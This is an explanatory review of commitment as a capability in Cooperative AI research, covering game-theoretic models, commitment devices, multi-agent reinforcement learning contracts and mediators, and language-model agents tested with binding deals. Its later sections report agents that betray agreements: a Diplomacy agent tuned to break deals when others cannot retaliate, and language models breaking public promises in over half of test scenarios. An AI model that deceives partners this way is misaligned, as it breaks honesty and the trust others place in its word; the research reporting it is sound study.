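# Commitment as a capability in Cooperative AI research

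## What does Cooperative AI mean by commitment, and why is it called a capability?

Cooperative AI is the study of how artificial intelligence can help people, organisations and machines work together for their joint benefit. It borrows heavily from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its main ideas is commitment, which means binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. A buyer who pays a deposit makes a commitment, and so does a firm that signs a contract with a penalty for late delivery.

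*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the field's research programme. Its eight authors, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, prepared it for a December 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The paper defines Cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. This definition takes each party's wishes as given. Getting an AI system to want what its owner wants is a separate problem, called alignment. Solving alignment would not be enough to ensure cooperation, because two perfectly aligned assistants working for people with partly opposed interests could still fail to strike a deal that both people would welcome.

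Dafoe and colleagues identified four capabilities that cooperation requires. Understanding is the ability to predict the consequences of actions and the behaviour of others. Communication is the ability to share information, including between parties with reasons to mislead each other. Commitment overcomes the temptation to back out of an arrangement, and institutions are the norms, rules and authorities that support the other three. In one of the paper's examples, a driver in heavy traffic wants to cross several lanes, and a second driver would make room, but only if the first keeps moving and does not settle in front. Both drivers may see the road perfectly well, but the second has no assurance that the first will keep moving.

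Machine-learning researchers had put much of their effort into games where this problem cannot come up. In chess or Go, one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no joint gain to secure by making promises. Dafoe and colleagues analysed citation patterns and found that 10 to 15 per cent of machine-learning papers' citations to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers.

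### Failure with nothing left to learn

Better understanding and communication fix failures caused by missing information. The argument for treating commitment separately is that cooperation can break down even when the parties know everything relevant. The clearest version of this argument comes from the study of war.

War is costly, so before it starts there should be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One answer is that each side has private information about its own strength and reasons to exaggerate it. Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, where a settlement exists but at least one side would have an incentive to renege on it later. He also allowed that some prizes cannot be divided, but found this explanation less persuasive.

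Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, used a small model to state the puzzle precisely. Two states dispute territory worth 1 in total. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the value, so A expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war. If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, each side expects 0.4. State B can offer A 0.4 and keep 0.6, gaining the 0.2 that war would have destroyed. With full information, B knows what to offer, so the states in this model never fight.

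Real ones do, and Powell's explanation is that a settlement has to last. If A is growing stronger fast, it will be able to demand more next year, and it cannot bind itself not to. B may then prefer to fight now, even though both sides fully understand the situation. Powell traced preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over strategically valuable territory to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. He also argued that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. Because fighting harms both sides, there is always some agreement they would both prefer, if they could hold each other to it. Dafoe and colleagues add the fair qualification that the two kinds of failure are often intertwined in practice, and that solving one can substitute for solving the other.

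### The Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without a binding promise

The standard model of a commitment problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players, Ann and Ben, each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each cell, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

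Ann does better by defecting whatever Ben does. She gets 3 instead of 2 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same is true for Ben, so they both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Talking does not help, because both already understand the game.

If Ann makes a binding promise to cooperate whatever Ben does, Ben gets 3 for defecting and 2 for cooperating, so he defects. Ann then gets 0, which is less than if she had promised nothing. If she instead binds herself to defect, Ben's best reply is to defect too. As *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also points out, no commitment by one player to a fixed action leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

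A conditional commitment does give Ben a reason to cooperate. Suppose Ann binds herself to the rule "I cooperate if and only if you do". Ben now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates. The rule needs enforcing only when Ben cooperates, because Ann is then tempted to defect and take 3 instead of 2. Ben would foresee this and would not trust a promise she could break. If Ben defects, Ann wants to defect anyway, because she gets 1 instead of 0. The mechanism that enforces the commitment must learn Ben's choice before it acts for Ann.

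The idea of committing to a conditional choice goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling in 1956, according to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021). When both players make such commitments, there may be several outcomes that satisfy them, or none. If Ann and Ben each commit to match the other, their commitments allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, without determining which one occurs. If Ann commits to match Ben and Ben commits to do the opposite of Ann, no outcome satisfies both commitments. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a commercial example in which two shops each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's, which they cannot both deliver.

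Their remedy is to make each commitment depend on the other player's commitment, never on the resulting action. They illustrate it with a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer, and each lawyer knows the other's type. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. Every pairing now has exactly one outcome. With the payoffs above, a spouse facing a flexible lawyer gets 2 by hiring a flexible one, 1 by hiring a tough one, and 1 or 0 by going without. It is therefore an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, meaning that neither gains by changing their choice alone.

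Kalai and colleagues then prove a general result for two-player games. With a rich enough set of such devices, players can reach in equilibrium any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent, while keeping the option of making no commitment. The attainable outcomes include bad ones. In the divorce example, two tough lawyers are also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the devices are mathematical constructs, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that the devices require agents to reveal their commitment strategies, which may be unrealistic.

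### Kinds of commitment, and what enforces them

Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments in two ways. A commitment is unilateral if one agent can make it alone, and multilateral if it takes effect only when several agents consent. It is unconditional if it fixes an action whatever happens, and conditional if it depends on what others do or on events.

Unilateral unconditional commitments are the easiest to make, because any step that is hard to reverse is enough. A large firm that adopts a technical standard commits itself this way, and smaller firms adjust. Such commitments help when agents need to settle on one of several stable outcomes. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly cannot turn the wheel avoids the crash but also gains an advantage over the other driver, which suggests that commitment serves threats as well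 as promises. Unilateral conditional commitments can do more but are harder to build, because the agent has to bind itself to a pattern of behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that, for this reason, most conditional commitments in society are multilateral, like legal contracts.

The boundary is not strict. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, US states pledge to give all their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states pledge the same. Each pledge is unilateral and conditional, but together they are equivalent to one unconditional multilateral agreement. The compact also avoids the two shops' problem, because each state's condition refers to the other states' pledges and not to how they eventually cast their votes.

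Commitments need something to enforce them, usually called a commitment device. A hard device removes options, as when an invading commander burns the boats so that the army cannot retreat. A soft device leaves the options open but changes their payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player always gains exactly 1 by defecting, so a penalty of more than 1 for defecting, applied to both players, makes cooperation the better choice for each. If only Ann accepts the penalty, the effect is the same as that of her unconditional promise, and Ben can still get 3 by defecting.

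Beyond the things an agent can do for itself, such as moving first or sinking costs, Dafoe and colleagues list four classes of device. One is reputation, which works as collateral because an agent that cheats loses trust it would have benefited from later. For example, Ann and Ben might play repeatedly, each cooperating until the other defects and then defecting for good. If *δ* is the probability that another round follows, cooperating throughout is worth 2/(1 − *δ*) on average, while defecting brings 3 once and 1 in each later round, or 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when *δ* is one half or more. Reputation can therefore bind partners who will probably meet again, but it does little for strangers unless others hear about the cheating.

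Delegation hands the decision to a trusted third party or a central authority. Contracts let parties consent to terms that such an authority, usually a legal system, will enforce. The fourth class, hardware, includes secure chips, cryptographic protocols, and "smart contracts", which are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically. These devices are attractive because they may not need a central authority. They can also support factual claims. For example, tamper-proof sensor recordings from a self-driving car would establish who did what in an accident.

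Dafoe and colleagues' research proposals follow from this list. They wanted formal languages for writing commitments that give a clear meaning to the actions taken under them, algorithms that find the best course of action to commit to, and algorithms that predict how agents respond when someone else commits. They also called for work on reputation platforms and mediation, and for studies of particular domains, such as disarmament, where a well-chosen commitment could leave everyone better off.

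### How the Foundation took the idea up

GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe then worked, says in its summary *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that the paper led to the creation of a $15 million charity. The charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, funds research meant to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, and Dafoe is one of its trustees.

The Foundation's fullest treatment of commitment is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). It defines making a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action, so that reneging would be impossible or bring significant costs. These two cases match the hard and soft devices of 2020. A commitment is credible when other actors believe that the one who made it will follow through. They can be wrong about whether an actor is bound. If Ann installs a perfect device in secret, Ben still expects her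 to defect, so he defects too. If she has no device but bluffs well, he cooperates even though nothing constrains her.

Hammond and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could make some commitments that people cannot. For example, an AI system might credibly commit to erasing whatever private information a negotiating partner reveals to it, which a person cannot do because people cannot reliably forget what they have learned.

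In its calls for proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation separates capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. It asks for definitions and measurements of capabilities in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*. In a companion call, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, it notes that a propensity such as punitiveness can help or hurt depending on context. The distinction is easy to apply to commitment in principle. Being able to enter a binding deal is a capability, while how readily an agent enters one, and whether it keeps its word when the penalty for breaking it is small, are propensities.

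The Cooperative AI Foundation has made modest grants for work involving commitment. It lists $134,175 for a NeurIPS 2023 contest built on Melting Pot, a suite of test games for agents that learn by trial and error. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams and tested "enforcement/commitment" among other skills. That label combines two different skills, making others comply and binding oneself. A 2024 grant of $140,000 went to Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard for work on Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the others respond as best they can. The leader's choice of strategy matters a great deal, as Ann's two promises show. A leader who commits to plain cooperation gets 0, while one who commits to the conditional rule gets 2.

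The largest sum came in June 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint funding call worth up to $10 million with the Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), supported by Google.org. As part of the rationale, the Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* cites ARIA's argument for infrastructure that would let agents enter into contracts securely, at scale and without intermediaries. The call covers the safety of interacting agents generally, and commitment is only one part of it, so the $10 million does not measure spending on commitment.

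The Cooperative AI Foundation has also become more selective. Its funding guidelines exclude projects that apply standard commitment or reputation mechanisms to AI agents without addressing what is distinctive about those agents, such as the fact that anyone can clone them. Cloning matters because the reputation argument above assumes that an agent that cheats keeps its bad record, and an operator can escape that record by deleting the agent and starting a fresh copy. The guidelines also exclude classical games like the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma unless the researchers have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents.

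### Does the ability belong to the agent or to the device?

Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperative capabilities as mostly cognitive skills of agents, though they also include properties of hardware and the capabilities of institutions. For commitment, "mostly" seems too strong, because by their own account each of the four classes of device depends on some social infrastructure. Ann's problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma was not a lack of intelligence. Even a very simple program can commit if a court or a chip will enforce its contracts, but negotiating skill cannot replace that enforcement.

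One exception, which Hammond and colleagues point out, is that AI agents might themselves serve as commitment devices, because they consist of code that other agents could in principle read. If Ben can inspect Ann's program and see that it cooperates with agents that cooperate, he doesn't need a court. But he still has to be sure that the program he read is the one running, which again requires outside verification. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of mutual transparency has no practical applications yet.

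The Foundation's own publications differ on whether to focus on the agent or the infrastructure around it. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes breaking cooperative behaviour down into the agent's capabilities and propensities, and leaves external infrastructure out of scope while acknowledging that it matters. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, instead asks which infrastructure choices let AI agents reach mutually beneficial outcomes. The sensible reading is probably that the power to commit belongs to an agent and a device together, while several distinct skills in using that power belong to the agent.

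Designing a commitment is one of them. Ann's two promises differ by one clause, which changes the payoff by 2 points. The shops with $50 discounts failed because they designed their commitments badly, so their honesty never came into question. Judging someone else's commitment requires different knowledge, namely whether it will hold and whether it changes one's own best move. If Ann offers a contract that fines each defector 0.5, Ben should notice that defecting still gains him 0.5 after the fine.

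Accepting matters only when a commitment needs consent, and an agent can fail at it by refusing a deal it has correctly judged to be good or by signing whatever it is offered. Unlike the other abilities, honouring a commitment does not always take skill. Under a hard device, the agent cannot do otherwise. Under a soft one, honouring depends on calculation when the penalty is large and on the agent's propensities when it is small. Researchers who have trained agents with such devices have often built the enforcement into the environment. Those experiments can test how well agents design, judge and accept commitments, but not whether they would keep one they were free to break.

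## How are commitments built into multi-agent reinforcement learning?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers place several agents in a shared environment, and each learns by trial and error to increase its own reward. In a social dilemma, where each agent gains by defecting (not cooperating) although all would be better off if all cooperated, agents trained this way end up defecting. Each agent adapts to the others' current behavior, and defecting earns it more reward whatever they do. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) trained two agents on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and both settled on defection.

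Researchers have added commitment devices to the environment and let the agents learn to use them. The designs differ in who proposes a deal, who must consent, what the deal binds and what enforces it.

### Contracts that bind actions

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, let agents sign contracts about their next moves. They studied games with three or more players in which every gain is someone else's loss. Two players can still gain together at a third's expense, but each may do better by letting its ally down. In 54 per cent of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, one player with a fixed strategy could put the other two in a social dilemma.

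Their main test was a game called Gifting. Three players start with five chips each, and on each turn a player gives one of its chips to a rival or discards it. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins, and joint winners split a prize of 1. If everyone discards, all three tie and get a third each. Two players who swapped chips would get half each, but either could accept a chip and give nothing back. Separately trained agents learned to discard everything. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied its partner's moves, the partner learned to give, so the agents could learn to respond to reciprocity but not to establish it themselves.

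In a three-player game with contracts, each player may make an offer on every turn by naming a partner, the action it wants from that partner, and the action it promises in return. If two players submit matching offers, the contract takes effect without the third player's consent. The environment enforces it by blocking every action except the promised ones. Two agents that could make contracts consistently took half the prize each and left nothing for a third agent that couldn't. When all three could make contracts, they competed for partners, and their rewards fluctuated during training.

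Hughes and colleagues also tried a softer device, which gave agents six turns to keep a promise and fined them 1 if they failed. This device is harder to learn to use because, early in training, agents act almost at random and break most of the contracts they sign. They would therefore learn to stop signing before they learned to keep promises. To prevent this, the researchers made agents offer randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. The agents eventually formed alliances but gave away fewer chips than under the hard device, probably because they did not always keep their contracts.

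### When agents can break their agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied broken promises in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe and negotiate before moving simultaneously. They took agents that had already learned to play without communicating, stopped them from learning further, and added a negotiation procedure. Any two agents could agree not to attack each other, or could agree on their exact moves for the next turn. The agents looked for deals by simulating what would follow and comparing each side's prospects with what it would get if the deal fell through.

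When deals were binding, agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate. With peace agreements, the advantage was up to 56 per cent. When some agents were allowed to break deals, an agent that signed deals and then chose its best move, assuming that its partner would comply, won two to three times as often as agents that always complied.

One defence was to stop negotiating with any agent that had broken a deal. A stronger defence was to punish the deal-breaker for the rest of the game by maximising the punisher's own chance of winning minus the deal-breaker's. When most agents were punishers, deal-breakers won less often than punishers did.

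Kramár and colleagues then tuned a deal-breaking agent to choose when to betray six agents that punish betrayal. It broke agreements only when the immediate gain was large and the others had little power left to retaliate. The best version honoured 99.8 per cent of its peace agreements and 99.7 per cent of its exact-move agreements, but these rates reflect careful timing rather than honesty. In the seven-player games where it broke a peace agreement, it did so on average in turn 82 of 101, and it won 53 per cent of those games. Across all games its advantage was slight, at 1.7 per cent with peace agreements and 1.0 per cent with exact-move agreements. Punishment made betrayal rare, but betrayal remained profitable. Punishing also puts the punisher at some disadvantage, so agents that kept learning might stop doing it.

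### Contracts that move reward

Binding actions has a further limit, which *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates with a test environment called Cleanup. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while someone keeps a nearby river clean, and cleaning itself earns nothing. No selfish agent would sign a contract that obliged it to clean without giving it reward in return. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) also raise the practical objection that a contract over actions may have to cover every combination of actions in every situation.

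In the design by Christoffersen and colleagues, one agent proposes a contract at the start and any other agent can veto it. The contract is a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on the situation and on what they do, and the transfers always sum to zero. It can also include a one-off transfer on signing. Agents remain free to act as they like, and the environment enforces the contract by adjusting their rewards.

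Suppose Ann and Ben face the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier and agree that a defector pays a cooperator 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Ann defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Ann now does better by cooperating whatever Ben does, and the same is true for him. Any transfer above 1 would have this effect. Both should accept the contract, because without it they would both defect and get 1 each.

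Giving each player half of the other's reward produces the same table. Ann and Ben would each have to hand over at least a third of their reward by the measure that Willis and colleagues propose. Kölle and colleagues found that the timing of such a promise matters. Their agents still learned to defect when they chose whether to share rewards at the same time as they chose a move, but learned to cooperate, although slowly, when they could trade lasting stakes in each other's rewards.

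### Why one proposer is enough, and what it can take

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that in games where every agent can see the full state of play and one agent can propose contracts from a rich enough set, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent would gain by departing at any point, including points that play never reaches. This requirement rules out empty threats, such as refusing to clean even under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile.

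In the proof, each of the other agents can secure its no-deal payoff by rejecting the contract, so the proposer can get at most the highest possible total payoff minus the others' no-deal payoffs. The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that prescribes the joint behaviour with the highest total payoff and sets the fine for any deviation at the most an agent could earn in the whole game. The other agents also make a signing payment equal to everything they gain over having no deal.

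The other agents gain nothing from these exact terms, so they are indifferent and might refuse. The proposer could persuade them to accept by offering each a tiny gain, but an even smaller gain would also work and leave the proposer with more. If they refused the exact terms, the proposer would therefore have no best offer, so refusal cannot be part of an equilibrium. The proposer also has no reason to propose a contract with a lower total payoff, because it would receive less than the maximum it can get.

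The same argument shows who benefits. Ann and Ben can earn 4 in total, and Ben gets 1 without a deal, so Ann can take 3 without leaving him worse off. To do this, she adds a term to the contract above that requires Ben to pay her 1 when he signs, and both still cooperate. Christoffersen and colleagues accept that this can be unfair, and suggest that designers could limit the transfers, though this might reduce total reward.

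Letting both sides propose contracts as a remedy can destroy the guarantee, because an agent may use its contract to steer play towards a position that gives it more power in later bargaining. In the paper's example, the first agent keeps the right to propose only as long as one player cooperates and the other defects. In equilibrium, it offers a contract that forces this outcome, which yields a total of 3 per round with the payoffs above, whereas mutual cooperation would yield 4.

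### Training agents to use transfers

The theorem does not show that agents will find these equilibria by trial and error. A proposer that tries a good contract early in training may get poor results because the other agents have not yet learned how to respond to it, and then abandon it. Christoffersen and colleagues' method, MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning), addresses this by training agents in two phases. In the first phase, the environment imposes randomly chosen contracts, and the agents learn how to play under each. In the second, their play is fixed, and they learn which contracts to propose and accept.

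The researchers tested groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents. They compared MOCA with plain contracting, which trains everything at once, and with separate training. They also compared it with gifting, where agents can give reward away without a contract, and with joint training, where a single controller chooses everyone's actions to maximise the total reward.

| Environment | What the contract rewards or penalises | Total reward |
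|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting | Contracting reached the maximum in all three group sizes |
| Public Goods | Investing too little in a shared fund | Joint training and plain contracting beat MOCA, especially in larger groups |
| Harvest | Eating apples where few are left to regrow | MOCA at least matched joint training with 4 and 8 agents; separate training won with 2 |
| Cleanup | Removing waste from the river | MOCA beat joint training, separate training and gifting; plain contracting struggled with 4 and 8 agents |
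| Emergency Merge | Cars staying behind an ambulance | MOCA, plain contracting and joint training did about equally well, and better than separate training |

With only two agents, Harvest is hardly a dilemma, since the grid is large enough for them to stay out of each other's way. MOCA sometimes beat joint training, though not the theoretical maximum, because joint training often failed to find the best combination of actions. Joint training uses a single controller to search through these combinations, and their number multiplies with every added agent.

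These experiments were much narrower than the theorem. The researchers wrote each type of contract by hand and let the proposer choose only one number, such as the payment per piece of waste. They left out signing payments and reported total reward, so the results provide little evidence about whether a trained proposer would take the whole gain.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

Agents can also commit by delegating to a mediator, a third party with a published plan. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside the agents. Each agent decides whether to join, and the mediator then acts for those that do. The environment enforces this by preventing agents that join from acting on their own until the commitment period ends.

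In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator that maximised its members' total reward was enough to produce cooperation. The agents joined about 96 per cent of the time. The mediator learned to cooperate if and only if both agents had joined, cooperating 98 per cent of the time when both had and about 1 per cent when only one had.

In larger groups, agents may free-ride. Suppose three agents can each contribute 1 to a fund, which is doubled and divided equally among them. If all contribute, each gains 1. If two join a mediator that always contributes for them, the third gains 4/3 by staying out. The mediator can remove this incentive by contributing only three quarters of the time when it has two members, which cuts the outsider's expected gain to 1, the same as it would get by joining. Ivanov and colleagues added training constraints so that members would do at least as well as if they left, and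 outsiders no better than if they joined. With two members, the constrained mediator learned to contribute 77 per cent of the time, close to the theoretical 75 per cent.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the simple mediator achieved a reward of 0.65 with three agents and almost nothing with 10 or 25. The constrained mediator achieved 0.89 with three agents, 0.83 with 10 and 0.82 with 25. In a repeated version with three agents, committing to the mediator for ten steps at a time instead of one raised the reward from 0.48 to 0.99 with the constrained mediator, and from 0.15 to 0.96 with the simple one.

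### Learned voluntary commitment

Zhu and colleagues use neither transfers nor mediators in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*. In the first of three stages, every agent announces an action it is willing to take. In the second, all agents see the announcements and each says whether it commits to the combined plan. In the third, the environment carries out the plan if every agent has committed; otherwise, all agents act freely.

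The method's main innovation is in how agents learn to propose. Let *P* be the probability that both Ann and Ben commit to mutual cooperation, and suppose that they defect if they have no deal. Ann's expected payoff is 2*P* + 1(1 − *P*) = 1 + *P*, so she gains from any change that makes Ben more likely to agree. Ordinary methods treat Ben's answer as part of the environment, but this algorithm calculates how a small change in Ann's way of proposing would alter Ben's probability of committing, and includes that effect in her update. The calculation requires a smooth function, so the algorithm uses a smooth approximation of Ben's yes-or-no answer. The algorithm also needs access to Ben's decision rule, or an estimate that Ann learns during training.

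An optional constraint penalises agents during training for proposals that would leave anyone worse off than no deal would. This speeds up the search for good agreements, but it also trains agents to give some weight to others' interests when making proposals, even though each agent remains free to refuse.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose and commit to mutual cooperation almost every time. The simple mediator came second, MOCA ended in mutual defection, and the constrained mediator did not settle on either outcome. The comparison with MOCA is unfair because Zhu and colleagues ran it without a hand-designed set of contracts. The original 2023 experiments relied on such a set, and MOCA reached the maximum in this game.

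In another game, no single round offers a deal that benefits both players. One player can gain 2 while the other loses 1, and every other outcome gives both 0. Agents that could commit to several rounds at once learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round.

In a public-goods game with 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents, the agents unanimously accepted more than 99 per cent of joint proposals, but not all of them contributed. Each contribution of 1 added 0.5 to total welfare, so full contribution would have produced 2.5 with five agents and 5 with ten. The actual totals were 1.99 and 3.66, or about four contributors out of five and seven out of ten. The others apparently free-rode under the agreements they had accepted. Accepting was still rational, because even the contributors did better than with no deal.

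*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) criticizes this line of work for concentrating on small matrix games, and calls for tests of longer negotiations among several parties under binding commitments. The criticism is mostly fair. Zhu and colleagues did include a game played on a short line of squares, but nothing as complex as Cleanup.

### Who makes sure that agents keep the deal?

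The three main designs all assume that the environment enforces deals perfectly and without using any resources. Even Hughes and colleagues' less strict device, which fines agents who break a deal, detects every breach and always collects the fine.

An enforcer outside a simulation would first have to find out what happened. For the simplest Cleanup contract, it would need to count the pieces of waste each agent removed. For the contract in the general proof, it would need to check far more, possibly every agent's action in every situation. Willis and colleagues leave the enforcement method open and note that different settings may need different methods.

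Some newer work drops the assumption of perfect enforcement. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), simulated countries propose agreements, accept or reject them, and then choose their climate policies separately. Nothing in the environment forces a country to carry out what it has accepted.

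## Do language-model agents cooperate when they can make binding deals?

The agents in the previous section had to learn by trial and error how to use one device. An agent built on a large language model can read the rules of an unfamiliar device and start using it, so researchers can test the same agent with several devices and compare the results.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made the first such comparison. It tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. The models played each game three times in every match-up, making more than 50,000 decisions in all. Agents were prompted to maximise their own points, and the games and actions had neutral labels to discourage textbook answers.

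The agents played four social dilemmas. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as Ann and Ben's. The second was a public-goods game, in which three players' contributions grow by half and all three share the total equally. In the third, the Traveller's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the seller who named it gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less, so each wants to undercut the other until both reach $2. In the fourth, the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the returns.

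With no mechanism to help them, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o, a 2024 model, cooperated about half the time, but it mostly free-rode in the public-goods game.

Letting agents announce their moves first is unlikely to make them cooperate. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a public promise in one-round games, then let them act in private with no penalty for breaking it. The models broke the promise in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The researchers had written the promises, which may have made the models more likely to break them. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models played ten-round games with an announcement before each move. Some treated announcements as binding and others as empty talk, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds.

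### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues tested two mechanisms without binding commitments. Under repetition, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players get a new partner every round and can see that partner's record. In one version, the record also covers the partner's earlier partners.

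The other two mechanisms are binding, and the agents write the terms themselves. Each agent proposes a mediator or a contract. A mediator's terms state which action it will take for its members, depending on how many agents join. A contract states, for each action, how many points a player who takes it receives from the others or gives to them. The agents then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the one with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. Each agent decides whether to join the winning mediator, but a winning contract takes effect only if every agent signs it.

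In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Binding? | Average with all six models | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer record | No | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, shorter record | No | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | No | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | Yes | 0.70 | 1.00 |
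| Contracts | Yes | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation of users switching to better-scoring models. All six models started with equal shares of the population, and those with higher scores gained share over 1,000 steps. No model changed its behaviour, so the scores near 1 mean that the models that came to dominate cooperated with each other. Without a mechanism, the same process favoured defectors and drove out GPT-4o.

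Repetition reached 0.99 without any binding commitment. This fits the calculation for Ann and Ben, who can sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is at least one half. Even before selection, repetition did better than contracts in the trust game (0.89 against 0.78). Contracts led overall because they did better in the public-goods game (0.88 against 0.33) and the Traveller's Dilemma (0.71 against 0.36).

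The case for binding deals is stronger among strangers, because reputation, the non-binding mechanism meant for strangers, worked worst. The models seem to have used their partners' records badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and showing them more history made the results worse.

### What the theorem guarantees

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player in a game strictly prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of that game, then adding any one of the mechanisms lets the players obtain the better outcome's payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, another round must be likely enough, and reputation also needs the longer record with no cut-off.

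In the proof, players cooperate until someone departs from the plan, and then return to the original equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator follows the rule that Ivanov and colleagues' mediator learned, so if Ben joins, Ann gets 2 by joining and at most 1 by staying out. The contract works like the one between Ann and Ben in the previous section.

However, universal defection is also an equilibrium. If Ben will reject every contract, Ann gains nothing by signing one, and vice versa. The theorem by Christoffersen and colleagues in the previous section excluded such wasteful outcomes but allowed a single proposer to take the whole gain. Requiring consent still has an advantage over letting players promise payments unilaterally. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that such promises do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's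 Dilemma.

### How well the agents wrote and used deals

Most of the proposed mediators and contracts were sound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to join. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the other two games. In the public-goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did, as did 81 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Contracts were harder to design for the trust game because its two players have different roles, but a contract had to set the same payments for both. Claude's proposed contracts for that game succeeded 83 per cent of the time, and the other models' 50 to 67 per cent.

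In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and all the agents signed the winning contract even more often. Since only one proposal takes effect, a group needs only one agent that can draft a good contract, provided the others recognise good terms.

Agents that signed contracts did not always get a fair share. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. In the public-goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects, although its average varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that usually disappeared as selection removed the occasional defectors.

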